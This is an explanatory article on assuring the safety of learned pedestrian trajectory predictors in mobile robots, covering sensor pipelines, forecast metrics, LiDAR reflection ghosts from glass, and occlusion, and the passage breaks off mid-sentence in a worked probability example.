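# Safety assurance of learned pedestrian trajectory predictors in mobile robots under sensor noise and occlusion

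## How a robot forecasts where people will walk

A pedestrian trajectory predictor is a model that uses a person's recent positions, and often those of people nearby, to forecast where that person is likely to be over the next few seconds. Mobile robots in warehouses, in hospitals and on pavements use these forecasts to plan their own motion. Most predictors in current research are learned, meaning that a neural network is trained on recordings of real pedestrians. A good test score does not by itself justify relying on such a model near people, and much of the difficulty starts with the sensors that supply its input.

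Robots need forecasts because they drive poorly when they react only to where people stand now. *Leveraging Pedestrian Detection and Tracking in Robotics Navigation* (Picello, Herrero et al., 2025) describes the "freezing robot problem", in which the planner finds no safe path through a group of people and the robot stops. A robot that anticipates a gap opening can keep moving, but it then relies on a forecast that may be wrong, based on measurements that can fail. Three failures are especially troublesome: LiDAR ghosts, which are groups of laser-scanner points where no object stands; occlusion, where an object or another person blocks the sensor's view; and ultra-wideband (UWB) radio ranging without line of sight, where an obstruction in the direct path usually makes the measured distance to a worn tag too long.

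### From sensor to motor command

The predictor is in the middle of a processing chain and typically receives only a short list of coordinates for each person. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (Al-Tawil, Jung and Al-Hamadi, 2026) describes the steps before prediction on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with a camera in its head. The camera produces colour images and depth images, in which each pixel holds a distance. Software pairs colour and depth images taken no more than 20 milliseconds apart, and a pose detector then finds the person's body landmarks. The pipeline keeps only the point midway between the hips, so the predictor receives no information about where the person is looking or whether they are pushing a trolley.

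The software still needs a distance for that point. It takes the median of the valid depth readings in a 7 × 7 pixel patch around the point, then uses the camera's geometry to convert the pixel and distance into a position in space. The median is a sensible guard against stray readings, but it discards the scatter among the readings in the patch, which would give some hint of how much to trust the position.

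A LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, needs a different detector. In one method that Picello and colleagues survey, the software projects the points onto a grid of the floor, groups them into blobs and uses a trained classifier to identify which blobs are people. Other parts of the robot's software may still treat a rejected blob as an obstacle, but the robot does not forecast that blob's path as a pedestrian's. The robot treats any accepted blob as a person, even if something else produced it.

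The software next links detections into tracks, each of which is the sequence of positions attributed to one person over time. This requires deciding which new detections belong to which existing person, usually with a matching rule such as taking the nearest detection. Many trackers also use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that extrapolates each person's motion to the next moment and then corrects the result with the new measurement. The filter can continue a track through a short gap in detections, but it can also continue the track on the wrong person when two people cross paths, an error called an identity switch. The tracker outputs one smoothed history per person and usually discards the raw measurements and the close alternative matches.

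Smoothing also introduces lag. Al-Tawil and colleagues follow their Kalman filter with a moving average that blends each new position into the old ones with a coefficient of 0.35. If that is the weight on the newest reading, as is usual, then at 30 frames a second the average trails a steadily walking person by about 0.06 s, or about 9 cm. This error is small but always in the same direction.

Their predictor takes 2 s of this smoothed motion and outputs the next 3 s. They have not yet connected it to navigation, so the back half of the chain has to come from another robot. Aslam, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction*, ran a small learned predictor on a delivery robot. Their planner uses model predictive control: ten times a second it searches for the series of velocity commands that best brings the robot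 towards its goal over a short horizon without breaking certain constraints. The constraint that protects people is

$$\lVert (x_t, y_t) - \hat{p}^{\,i}_t \rVert \;\ge\; r_r + r_p ,$$

where $(x_t, y_t)$ is the robot's planned position at time $t$, $\hat{p}^{\,i}_t$ is the forecast position of person $i$ at the same time, and $r_r$ and $r_p$ are fixed safety radii around robot and person. What leaves the planner is a forward speed and a turning speed for the motors.

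This inequality uses a forecast position and two constants, but it doesn't account for how the sensors arrived at the position or how sure the predictor was. If the system never tracks a worker, it adds no circle for the robot to avoid, and if it tracks a ghost, it adds a full-size one. Aslam and colleagues tested the system in 20 runs with one to three people walking set routes, using a simple constant-velocity forecast in half the runs for comparison. These runs show that the chain works in real time on a physical robot, but they provide little evidence about crowds or failing sensors.

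### The forecasting task and its scores

Researchers mostly compare predictors on ETH/UCY, a pair of pedestrian video collections with five scenes between them. *Social Graph Mamba* (2026) describes the standard protocol as training on four scenes and testing on the fifth. The model usually receives 8 observed positions, 0.4 s apart, and predicts the next 12. The input for one person is $x_{-7}, \dots, x_0$, each a point on the ground plane, and the output is $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{12}$. Researchers count these as 3.2 s of history and 4.8 s of future. For someone walking at 1.4 m/s, successive positions are 0.56 m apart and the last forecast position is 6.7 m ahead.

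Two scores dominate. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between forecast and true position, averaged over the 12 steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the same distance at the last step only:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{t=1}^{12} \lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert , \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}_{12} - y_{12} \rVert .$$

Researchers then average both over all the people in the test data. Suppose a model predicts someone's direction exactly but gets their speed wrong by 0.2 m/s. The position error grows by 8 cm a step, which gives an ADE of 0.52 m and an FDE of 0.96 m. Al-Tawil and colleagues report an average ADE of 0.29 m and FDE of 0.51 m on ETH/UCY, about what a steady speed error of 0.11 m/s would produce.

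People at a junction may go left or right, and a single forecast that splits the difference can be wrong both ways. Many predictors therefore output a set of possible paths, and this calls for another score. The common choice is minADE20, the ADE of the best of 20 sampled forecasts:

$$\mathrm{minADE}_{20} = \min_{k=1,\dots,20} \; \frac{1}{12}\sum_{t=1}^{12} \lVert \hat{y}^{(k)}_t - y_t \rVert .$$

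Choosing the sample with the minimum error requires the true path, so a robot cannot do it at the time of the forecast. *Social Graph Mamba* calls this choice "oracle selection". The resulting error can be much lower than the average over all samples. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) reports that SingularTrajectory has an ADE of 0.35 m on the ETH scene when only the best sample counts, and 1.47 m when the score is a mean over 20 samples.

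### The main kinds of predictor

Researchers used to write the physics of walking by hand, treating pedestrians as particles attracted by goals and repelled by obstacles. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins et al., 2025) reviews the learned models that have largely replaced these methods. Recurrent networks process a track one position at a time and keep a memory of earlier positions. Transformers compare every position with every other, so their computation grows with the square of the number of positions. The newer state space models, mostly variants of Mamba, are designed to relate positions just as far apart with computation that grows only in proportion to their number. To predict several possible futures, a designer can combine any of these models with a generative method (adversarial networks, variational autoencoders, diffusion models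 or normalising flows), which turns random numbers into plausible paths. Large language models have so far mainly supplied context about the scene.

*MamMA* (Long, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a Mamba-based predictor that uses position histories, a map of obstacles built from LiDAR data, and a label for whether each pedestrian is distracted, for instance by a phone. On JRDB, a data set recorded from a mobile robot, the best of its three forecasts had an ADE of 0.55 m, against 0.68 m for the best of seven earlier models. The 0.55 m figure is not comparable with a best-of-20 figure, since more samples make the minimum smaller. Long and colleagues supplied the distraction labels themselves, but a working robot would need another detector to produce them.

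### Why benchmark tracks are cleaner than a robot's

The ETH and UCY scenes were filmed from above, and the recorded positions depend heavily on careful human annotation. *A Survey on Human-aware Robot Navigation* (2021) reports that ETH was filmed at 25 frames per second and annotated by hand at 2.5, which gives the 0.4 s step. *Multimodal Interaction-aware Motion Prediction for Autonomous Street Crossing* (2018) describes the UCY annotations as splines, with one smooth curve per pedestrian. These curves have no jitter. A human annotator is also unlikely to lose track of someone who passes behind another person, because people seldom hide each other when seen from above and the annotator can rewind the video.

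A common way to locate a person from a single image is to assume that the bottom edge of the detected outline touches the floor and calculate where the line of sight through that edge meets the ground. If something hides the person's feet, this method overestimates their distance, and the error is larger when the camera is lower. Suppose a box on the floor hides the lowest 30 cm of a worker who stands 5 m away. With a camera 1 m above the floor, the estimated distance is 7.1 m, which is more than 2 m too far. With a camera 10 m up, the error is about 15 cm.

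*EgoTraj-Bench* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2025) measures how a robot's tracking errors affect its forecasts. It pairs tracks extracted from a moving robot's video with clean tracks of the same people from overhead cameras. In the robot's tracks, 37% of positions failed a validity check, which required that enough of the person be visible and that the implied speed stay under 2 m/s. The remaining errors included identity switches, drift in the robot's estimate of its own motion, and distortion near the edges of the image.

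With clean histories, one strong predictor has a minADE20 of about 0.20 m on ETH/UCY. Liu and colleagues found that this error rose to 0.67 m with noisy first-person histories, but those first-person views were computer renderings of the ETH/UCY scenes, with larger position errors than the real robot recordings. On the real recordings the same predictor scored 0.21 m, and they give no clean-history score for comparison. It is therefore well supported that noisy histories increase prediction error, but the size of the increase on any particular robot remains unknown.

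Al-Tawil and colleagues call the mismatch the "train-deploy pipeline gap" and address it by running the same detection and smoothing code on the training data as on the robot. The idea is reasonable, but their evaluation doesn't test it. The ETH/UCY scores above come from positions taken directly from the annotation files, which bypasses the sensor pipeline. The data they did run through the pipeline consisted of 145 overlapping windows of one person walking indoors. For the robot, they show forecasts drawn over live video but don't measure the error.

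### What assurance means

Assurance is a justified claim that a specific robot is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific place. For a trajectory predictor, the claim might be that a cart in a particular warehouse, moving at up to 1.5 m/s, can rely on the predictor's forecasts to keep its risk of colliding with walking staff below a given level. The justification consists of evidence and the reasoning that connects it to the claim. If the speed limit is raised or the shelving is moved, someone has to check whether the reasoning still holds.

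People often cite accuracy, reliability or robustness in place of safety. Accuracy is how closely forecasts match what happened in a particular dataset, and an ADE of 0.29 m on five scenes filmed from above involves no robot. Reliability is how consistently a component does its specified job over time. A predictor that outputs 12 positions every 100 milliseconds for a year without crashing is reliable software, even if it places every worker a metre too far to the left. Robustness is how little the output worsens when the input does, but a robust predictor can still be no help to a person the detector missed. All three kinds of evidence can go into an assurance argument, but someone still has to relate them to the specific floor, speed and people involved.

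### A robot, a glass partition and a side aisle

For example, a robot might be travelling at 1.5 m/s along a warehouse aisle with a glass partition on one side when a worker wearing a UWB tag walks out of a side aisle at 1.4 m/s, across the robot's path. The glass can reflect laser pulses and create ghosts. The shelving at the corner can hide the worker from the sensors and block the direct radio path to the tag.

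The figures are illustrative. With a reaction time $t_r$ of 0.3 s and steady braking $a$ of 1 m/s², the robot at speed $v$ needs

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 0.45 + 1.125 \approx 1.58\ \text{m}$$

to stop, and it takes 0.3 + 1.5 = 1.8 s to do so. In that time the worker covers about 2.5 m. The stop is over before the fifth of the 12 forecast positions falls due at 2.0 s, so the early steps of the forecast decide whether the robot brakes in time.

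If we treat the robot and the worker as points on a collision course, then at the last moment when braking still helps, the robot is 1.58 m from the crossing point and would reach it in 1.05 s without braking. The worker is still almost 1.5 m short of that point. The robot has to brake for where the worker is about to be, because the floor directly ahead of it is empty and a robot that responded only to people already in its path would keep going.

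The conventional history of 8 observed positions is too long for this scene. Eight positions span 2.8 s from first to last, or 3.9 m of walking. To have a full history by that last moment, the robot would have had to detect the worker 5.4 m before the crossing point, far back in the side aisle, while the robot was still nearly 6 m away around the corner. In practice the predictor would start from two or three positions. Aslam and colleagues fill the missing part of a history by repeating the first observed position, so the model's input would show a worker who stood still and then abruptly began to walk.

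## LiDAR ghosts and false pedestrians

In the warehouse example, the shelving leaves the predictor with too few measurements of the worker. The glass partition can produce false measurements, which make the robot detect a second worker who does not exist.

LiDAR ghosts usually come from reflection. Other faults can also create false pedestrian tracks, but they need different remedies. Averaging scans reduces random range noise, which scatters points around a real surface, but it doesn't reduce ghosts. *Ghost-FWL* (Ikeda, Hara et al., 2026) combined about 50 frames taken from the same spot, which suppressed the random noise but strengthened the ghosts, because a reflection off fixed glass comes back after the same delay every time. When a classifier mistakes a pillar for a person, the points are in the right place and only the label is wrong, so the robot still has to steer around the pillar.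 A stale track, which the tracker keeps extrapolating after the person has gone, has no current points supporting it, whereas a ghost can have new points in every scan.

Interference and mixed returns can also put points in empty space. A pulse from another robot's LiDAR can reach the sensor while it is waiting for its own echo and create a point, usually an isolated one, at a meaningless distance. Newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses and give them a recognisable pattern, which helps to reject light from other sources. As Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) point out in *MirrorGuard*, this does nothing against ghosts, which come from the sensor's own pulses. Mixed returns occur at the edges of objects. If half of a beam hits a worker's shoulder and the other half hits the shelf behind, some sensors report a distance in between. The false points form a thin trail attached to a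 real person, which can shift that person's estimated position but seldom looks like a second person.

### How glass produces a walking ghost

A LiDAR locates a point from the direction in which it fired the pulse and the time the echo took to return. When the pulse hits glass, part of it passes through and part reflects. Shao, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *GRAR* that modern low-emissivity glazing is clear to the eye but reflects strongly at the near-infrared wavelengths that LiDARs use. If the reflected part of the pulse reaches a worker, it scatters off their clothing, and a little of it returns to the sensor via the glass. Because the distance calculation assumes a straight path, it places the point beyond the glass on the original line of fire, at a distance equal to the length of the folded path from robot to glass to worker.

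For a flat reflecting surface, Bouferroum and colleagues write the position of the false point as

$$p = q - 2\,\big((q - m)\cdot n\big)\,n ,$$

where $q$ is the worker's true position, $m$ is any point on the surface and $n$ is a unit vector perpendicular to it. This is the worker's mirror image, as far behind the glass as the worker is in front of it.

Suppose the robot is at the origin, driving along the x-axis at 1.5 m/s, with the glass parallel to its path and 2 m to its left. The worker came out of the side aisle on the right a little earlier than in the collision case above, has already crossed the robot's path, and is now at (3.75, 0.5), still walking towards the glass at 1.4 m/s. By the formula, the ghost appears at (3.75, 3.5), which is 1.5 m behind the glass. The pulse travels 2.93 m to the glass and another 2.20 m to the worker, so the sensor reports an object 5.13 m away. Other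 pulses reach the worker directly, at 3.78 m, so the robot's data now shows two people.

The worker is leaving the robot's path, but the ghost is walking towards it at 1.4 m/s and would reach it in 2.5 s, just as the robot arrives at the same point. A predictor that ignores the glass would therefore forecast a collision with somebody who would have to walk through the partition. The real worker has to turn within about a second to avoid the glass, and the ghost will turn too, so the false alarm should be short. The robot also has 3.75 m available and needs only 1.58 m to stop, so it may only slow down, though even that would be unnecessary.

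### Checking the motion and checking the map

An obvious defence is to reject tracks that don't move like a person. It fails here because reflection in a fixed plane preserves distances. If the worker moves from $q_1$ to $q_2$ between two scans and the ghost from $p_1$ to $p_2$, then

$$\lVert p_2 - p_1 \rVert = \lVert q_2 - q_1 \rVert .$$

The ghost has the worker's step length, speed and acceleration, so the 2 m/s limit that Liu and colleagues used to screen out implausible tracks would not remove it. Bouferroum and colleagues tested a published detector, which looks for inconsistencies over time, on real recordings in which a roadside mirror reflected the approaching car. The detector missed all 191 phantoms. These were cars, not people, but the geometry of the reflection is the same.

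Reflections in ordinary glass are often less tidy than this. Shao and colleagues describe partial and distorted copies, which might give a ghost a broken or jittery track. A ghost exists only while the line from the robot to it passes through the pane, so its track tends to begin and end at the pane's edges, but so does the track of a real person seen through a window.

A check against a wall map can do better if the map includes the glass. The check tests whether the straight line from the robot to the point crosses a mapped surface. If that surface is opaque, the point must be a ghost, since no direct pulse could have reached anything behind it. Bouferroum and colleagues build their mirror defence partly on this rule. With clear glass, the point could be a ghost or a real person in the next room, and the map alone isn't enough to distinguish them. The planner may not need that distinction,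 because neither can walk through a fixed partition, so it could ignore any part of a forecast that comes through the glass. This would remove the false alarm in the example above, but it would be dangerous at a glass door, and it needs care near the end of a partition, where a real person could walk round.

Robots often build their maps with LiDAR, which doesn't detect glass reliably. Jiang, Miyagusuku and colleagues explain in *Glass Confidence Maps Building Based on Neural Networks Using Laser Range-finders* that laser scanners detect glass only at certain angles, so a glass partition can be missing from the map. *3DRef* (2024) reports that reflections also create "phantom" walls in robots' maps, and that the robots then avoid these walls.

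Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to fill these gaps in *GlassGuard* by combining a camera with LiDAR on a wheeled robot, which they drove 2.1 km through nine scenes. On a grid of 1 m cells, the version with a panoramic camera found 85% of the glass at some point during the runs. It also wrongly marked an average of about 15 free cells within 10 m of the robot as occupied. This is a large improvement on the earlier methods they tested, but a ghost check that relied on this map would still have gaps. In a warehouse with only a few partitions, drawing them on the map from the building plans is probably better, provided somebody updates the map when a partition moves.

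### What a ghost does to the robot's behaviour

The best evidence on braking comes from a simulated road vehicle. Bouferroum and colleagues connected Autoware, an open-source driving system, to a simulator and placed a mirror beside a junction so that the car encountered its own reflection. The planner stopped the car in all 20 runs with the reflection and in none of the 20 runs with the mirror present but its reflection switched off. The stops were short, with a median of 0.88 s at one of the two mirror angles, but in five further runs at that angle with a second car behind, the second car hit the first every time. The mirror was opaque and deliberately placed, so the results show that a strong, well-positioned reflection can stop the car, but not how often ordinary glass would. A slow warehouse robot is much less likely to be hit from behind, but one that stops without visible cause in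 front of a person pushing a trolley can still cause harm.

A ghost may also distort the forecasts of real people. Many predictors use neighbours' positions because people slow down or step aside for each other. In the example, the worker and the ghost are 3 m apart and approaching head-on at a combined 2.8 m/s. A model that has learned how people avoid each other could well forecast that the worker will swerve, although the worker sees only a sheet of glass. The robot would then have a wrong forecast for a person it had detected correctly. A constant-velocity forecast would avoid this problem because it ignores neighbours.

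How much LiDAR ghosts of pedestrians affect trajectory prediction remains unknown. Ikeda and colleagues measured the removal of ghost points, the accuracy of the robot's own localisation and the number of false pedestrians in single frames. They warn that ghosts can pass through tracking and lead to wrong trajectory predictions, which is plausible, but they did not run a tracker or a trajectory predictor.

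### Removing ghosts from the data

Most earlier removal methods locate the glass, reflect each suspect point back across it and look for a matching real object. Shao and colleagues note that the scanner may get too few returns from the glass for the software to locate it, and that the reflected copy may be too incomplete to match. Their method addresses both problems, but they developed it for stationary survey scanners. On a robot, the real object may also be out of view. The shelving in the example could block direct pulses to the worker while the glass opposite still reflects the worker, and the search for a match would then find nothing.

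In that situation the ghost is a misplaced measurement of a real person, and deleting it throws away an early warning. *Mapping with Reflection* (2019) instead uses a LiDAR that records two returns per pulse to find the window pane, then mirrors the reflected points back to their true positions. This lets it map objects outside the direct line of sight. It also keeps the points from real objects behind the window.

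Most LiDARs report only the distances of the strongest echoes and discard the rest of the signal. Ikeda and colleagues use a full-waveform LiDAR, which records how the intensity of the returning light varies over time. Their recordings have up to 700 intervals of about a nanosecond, each equivalent to 15 cm of range. The height and shape of an echo may help to show whether it came directly from an object or via glass. Commercial sensors don't normally expose these data, so the team had to build a system to extract them from the LiDAR's internal electronics.

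The dataset has 24,412 annotated frames from ten indoor and outdoor scenes. To label the echoes, the team made a separate 3D map of each scene and marked the glass by hand. An echo is labelled as glass if it lies in a marked glass region, as an object if it lies within 0.5 m of a mapped surface, and as a ghost if it lies in the zone behind the glass and more than 0.5 m from any mapped surface. All other echoes are labelled as noise. As written, this rule would also label a real person behind the glass as a ghost if they were absent when the team made the map. Experts reviewed the labels and may have corrected such cases, but a model trained on any remaining errors could learn to delete echoes from real people.

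The removal model is a neural network that first learns to reconstruct hidden parts of unlabelled waveforms, including the position, height and width of their peaks. A small classifier then labels each echo using what the network has learned, and the software deletes the points from predicted ghosts. On three scenes not used in training, the model detected 75.1% of ghost peaks in the waveforms. After the waveforms were converted to 3D points, it removed 91.8% of the ghost points.

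Ghosts also disturb localisation, because the robot tries to align its scans with surfaces that don't exist. This affects the wall-map check, since a robot that misjudges its own position will also misjudge where the glass is. Ikeda and colleagues compared their method with two standard outlier filters, using 231 frames along 23.4 m of travel. The table gives the mean position error in metres.

| Data used for localisation | No outlier filter | Statistical filter | Radius filter |
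|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two strongest echoes | 1.25 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Three strongest echoes | 2.49 | 1.23 | 0.89 |
| Ghost removal | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The statistical filter removes points that are unusually far from their nearest neighbours, and the radius filter removes points with fewer than 50 others within half a metre. Both help, but a dense reflection of a wall has many neighbours and can pass either filter. Ghost removal without any outlier filter had a lower mean error than the best result without ghost removal. The route was short and the errors varied widely, so the evidence that ghost removal reduces error is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the reduction.

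### False people and deleted people

Ikeda and colleagues also measured how often ghosts become false pedestrians by running a detector trained on road data over 102 frames from four scenes with glass. With ordinary processing, it reported 67.9% to 75.8% of the ghost reflections as pedestrians, and ghost removal cut this to 1.34%. These percentages are shares of the ghosts present in scenes chosen for their glass, so they don't show how many false pedestrians a robot would meet in an hour of driving past a partition. None of these studies of ghosts and glass gives such a field rate, though research on people tracking may.

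A ghost rate measured in one period may not hold in the next. *Sudden Mirrored Ghost Reflections*, a robot developer's post on the user forum of the LiDAR maker Ouster, describes a sensor that had worked well for months and then, 11 hours into a run, began to show a mirrored copy of a person. The post doesn't establish the cause, but it is a reason for caution about treating a few months without ghosts as proof that a site has none.

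A more serious omission is that Ikeda and colleagues do not report how many real people their method deletes. A false person usually just delays the robot, but a deleted person has no forecast and no safety circle in the planner. Raising the confidence required to call an echo a ghost from 50% to 70% reduced the share of ghost peaks detected from 75.1% to 62.2%. The stricter setting presumably spares more real points, but without a count of the real points deleted, nobody can choose the threshold on safety grounds.

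A filter that removes ghosts is most likely to delete real people when they are near or behind glass. Koch, May and colleagues, in *Detection of Specular Reflections in Range*, describe an earlier mirror detector that makes false identifications when a matt object is directly behind a transparent one, and a clothed person is a matt object. Bouferroum and colleagues are unusual in measuring how much of the real scene their filter removes. When they placed a simulated pedestrian next to a phantom, the filter removed at most 7.2% of the pedestrian's points, which would probably leave enough for a detector. On real road recordings, the detector still found 3,275 of 3,296 real objects after filtering. They haven't tested the filter on glazed facades, where real objects can be visible behind the reflecting surface, which the filter assumes never happens.

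Filtering also takes time. The full-waveform method processes 2.35 full frames a second on a workstation graphics card, and the warehouse robot would travel 0.64 m in the time each frame takes. Bouferroum and colleagues' filter is much faster, but it holds back suspicious points until it has processed several scans. Those points reached the driving system 0.73 s after the scan, against 0.13 s for the rest. If the delayed points came from a real worker, the extra 0.6 s would lengthen the robot's stopping distance from 1.58 m to 2.48 m, even though the filter had deleted none of them.

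## Occlusion and people the robot cannot see

A ghost filter can delete or delay the points from a real worker. Occlusion also removes points, because an object or another person blocks the sensor's view. The effect on the forecast depends on how much the robot has seen. A partly visible person has a track with biased positions. Someone who walks behind a pillar for a moment has a track with a gap. Someone the robot has never seen has no track. Papers often call all three cases "occlusion", but a method that repairs gaps cannot help with a person who has no track.

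### Partly visible people

As described earlier, a box that hides a worker's feet makes a camera misjudge the worker's distance. Occlusion can also make a LiDAR misjudge the worker's speed. Suppose a worker who is 0.5 m wide as seen from the robot walks out from behind a shelf at 1.4 m/s, and the software uses the centre of the visible points as the worker's position. The visible strip widens at 1.4 m/s, but its centre moves at only half that speed. The worker therefore appears to walk at 0.7 m/s for the 0.36 s they take to emerge fully. At ten scans a second, this affects three or four positions, which may be all the data the predictor has on the worker. If it forecasts 2 s ahead at the apparent speed, the error is 1.4 m, and the predicted arrival time is too late.

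A detector that estimates the person's full outline from the visible part can reduce this bias. The remaining error still tends to point in one direction, so averaging over scans doesn't remove it.

### Tracks with gaps

*Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors* (Mun, Itkina et al., 2022) defines an occlusion as short-term if the robot saw the person within a recent time window, 1 s in the experiments, and as long-term otherwise. This puts a person who vanished 2 s ago in the same class as someone the robot has never seen, although the robot could still use the first person's old track.

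When a person is hidden briefly, the tracker extrapolates their position, which works if they keep walking. If a worker at 1.4 m/s stops behind a pillar to read a label, the extrapolated position is 1.4 m wrong after one second. When the worker reappears, the predictor must forecast from a history with missing positions, but most predictors are designed for complete histories.

Long, Bardaro and colleagues (2025) compare three ways to handle pedestrians with incomplete position histories in *A Spatio-temporal Graph Network Allowing Incomplete Trajectory Input for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*. The usual one is to discard these pedestrians. This improves the average score by removing hard cases, but the robot gets no forecast for a person it can see. Another is to pad each missing position with (0, 0). If a person is at (5, 2), the padded track contains a jump of 5.4 m in 0.4 s, which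 the model may treat as real movement.

The STGN-IT model uses zeros as placeholders for missing data and adds a four-number code that marks which data are real. The code is four ones if the person is visible in both the current and previous frames, and four zeros if they are hidden now. If they have just reappeared, it is two ones and two zeros, because their position is valid but the step from the previous frame isn't. The network converts the code and the position data into features and multiplies them together, which lets it suppress the placeholders. A recurrent network then fills in the missing features from earlier frames.

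They tested the model on STCrowd, LiDAR recordings from a stationary stand, with the usual 8 observed and 12 predicted positions. The table gives the ADE in metres for the best of three forecasts. For the last column, they randomly removed about 10% of the data from the input histories.

| Model | Complete histories only | Natural gaps included | Further positions removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| STGN-IT | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
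| STGN-IT without the code | 0.32 | 0.46 | not reported |
| STIGCN | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| SGCN | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Social-Implicit | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The code cut the error from 0.46 m to 0.35 m when histories had gaps, and made little difference when they were complete. This comparison isolates the code's effect better than the comparison with other models does, because STGN-IT also uses a map of nearby obstacles. Social-Implicit was slightly better than STIGCN on complete histories but clearly worse once gaps were included, so a benchmark with complete histories is a poor guide to choosing a predictor for a robot.

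STGN-IT still needs the person visible in the latest frame and in at least three of the last eight. It can forecast sooner after a gap, but it makes no forecast while the person is hidden. The artificial gaps, made by removing positions at random, are also easier than many real ones, because random removal usually leaves valid positions on either side of the missing one, while a pillar hides a person for several frames in a row.

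A robot in a dense crowd may do better not to track everyone individually. Wang and Steinfeld (2026), in *LiDAR-based Crowd Navigation with Visible Edge Group Representation*, represent a group of pedestrians by the edge that the LiDAR can see. In their simulations, the accuracy of group predictions had only a marginal effect on navigation in crowds, and the simpler representation was comparably safe and ran faster. This result is plausible for people inside a group, since the robot has no reason to drive between them, but the method doesn't help with a lone worker behind a shelf.

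### People with no track

In the warehouse example, the robot and the worker are on a collision course. Suppose the robot passes 0.5 m from the end of the shelving and the worker walks 0.5 m beyond the shelf's edge. The robot then has no line of sight to the worker until it is 1.04 m from the crossing point, 0.69 s before the collision, but it needs 1.58 m to stop.

At the last moment when braking would have prevented the collision, the predictor has no positions for the worker and outputs nothing. Even a predictor with an average displacement error (ADE) of zero on every tracked person would output nothing, and its ADE would stay at zero because the average includes only people for whom it made a forecast. Statistical guarantees about forecasts don't cover people without forecasts either.

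A small change of route would help more. If the robot passed just over 1.0 m from the shelving, it could see the worker just as it had to start braking. This assumes the aisle is wide enough, and it leaves no time to build up a track before braking.

The missing track can also come from a different sensor. In *Out-of-Sight Embodied Agents*, Zhang, Xu and Fu (2025) forecast where a hidden person would appear in the camera's image, a task they call Out-of-Sight Trajectory prediction. The hidden person carries a device that reports noisy positions, such as a phone with GPS. The system also uses two tracks for each visible person, one from the camera and one from a positioning sensor.

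The first step is denoising, in which a transformer smooths the hidden person's sensor track. A second network compares the two tracks of each visible person and estimates a matrix $M_t$ that converts positions in the world into positions in the image at time $t$. In simplified form, the projection is

$$\begin{pmatrix} u_t \\ v_t \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = M_t \begin{pmatrix} X_t \\ Y_t \\ Z_t \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

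where $(X_t, Y_t, Z_t)$ is the denoised position and $(u_t, v_t)$ is the corresponding point in the image. A third network forecasts the next 100 image positions from the last 100. Zhang and colleagues call the denoising unsupervised because they have no clean sensor tracks to learn from. Training does use the hidden person's true path in the image, which is available because they hid the person artificially.

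They tested the method on Vi-Fi, which combines video with data from pedestrians' phones, and on the mobile-robot dataset JRDB. On their main error measure, which they describe as an average distance in pixels, the method scored 11.2 against 14.1 for a standard transformer on Vi-Fi, and 11.1 against 16.7 on JRDB. The advantage almost disappeared on final displacement error, where the method scored 13.6 against 13.8 on Vi-Fi and 11.8 against 12.0 on JRDB.

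The JRDB result is also weak evidence about positioning sensors, because its "sensor" tracks are the centres of boxes that people drew by hand, with interpolation between labelled frames. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues added noise, drift, spikes and dropouts to the inputs at several strengths, and the forecast error was 12.1602 every time. They interpret this as robustness, but an error identical to four decimal places more likely means that the disturbance was tiny compared with the input values or never reached the model.

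The idea suits the warehouse worker, who wears a UWB tag, although the shelving also blocks the direct radio path. The robot's planner would need positions on the floor in metres, and pixel errors don't show how accurate those would be. This method would not detect a visitor without a tag.

### Inferring a hidden person from visible ones

People often slow down or turn when someone is about to cross their path. A robot that sees this reaction could infer the presence of a person it can't see, an idea known as "people as sensors".

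Ranaraja (2024), in *Occlusion aware obstacle prediction using people as sensors*, turns this into explicit geometry. The method watches for sudden turns within one-second pieces of a person's track. It then guesses that there is an obstacle in front of the person or to one side. For an obstacle in front, the distance is

$$d = \frac{c}{\tan\theta} ,$$

where $\theta$ is the turning angle and $c$ is the clearance that people normally keep. With a clearance of 0.5 m, a turn of 30° suggests an obstacle 0.87 m ahead, and a turn of 10° suggests one 2.8 m ahead. People also turn because they have changed their mind, so the method removes guesses that contradict the LiDAR and combines those that agree.

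In 80 simulated set-ups, Ranaraja counted a guess as wrong if no obstacle or person was within 40 cm of it. Between 0% and 12% of guesses were wrong, depending on their distance from the robot. At 2.5 to 3 m, 64% of guesses corresponded to something hidden from the robot. These percentages are shares of the method's guesses, so they don't show how many hidden people it missed. Random guesses in a cluttered scene would also sometimes land within 40 cm of an object, and the results don't include a comparison with random guessing. The abstract mentions real-world experiments, but the results cover only simulations.

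Mun and colleagues trained a network to infer where unseen people are from what the robot can observe. During training, one part of the network encodes a complete map of where everyone is. Another part receives only the robot's observations from the last second and learns to produce the same encoding. A driving policy, trained by trial and error, uses this encoding to choose the robot's velocity. In 500 simulated test runs with six people, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 91% of runs, against 82% for a policy that used the same observations without the inference. A version given the complete map succeeded in 97%.

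It is less clear that the improvement comes from finding hidden people. Mun and colleagues also trained policies with complete maps, and the same training technique raised success from 87% to 97% even though there were no hidden people to infer. In the hidden areas, the maps reconstructed from the encoding were hardly better than the raw observations, with error scores of 398 and 400. Mun and colleagues attribute this to the network learning what matters for driving rather than an exact map. This may be right, but a general improvement in training would produce much the same results. They report only one case from a physical robot, in which three people suddenly turned right and the robot correctly inferred someone on their left.

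Both methods depend on the visible people having noticed the hazard. In the example, another worker might be walking down the main aisle ahead of the robot, with the same shelving between them and the side aisle. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone is about to come out. Suppose also that people who can see such a person change course 80% of the time, and that people change course for unrelated reasons 5% of the time. If the visible worker walks straight on, a robot that assumes they have a clear view would calculate

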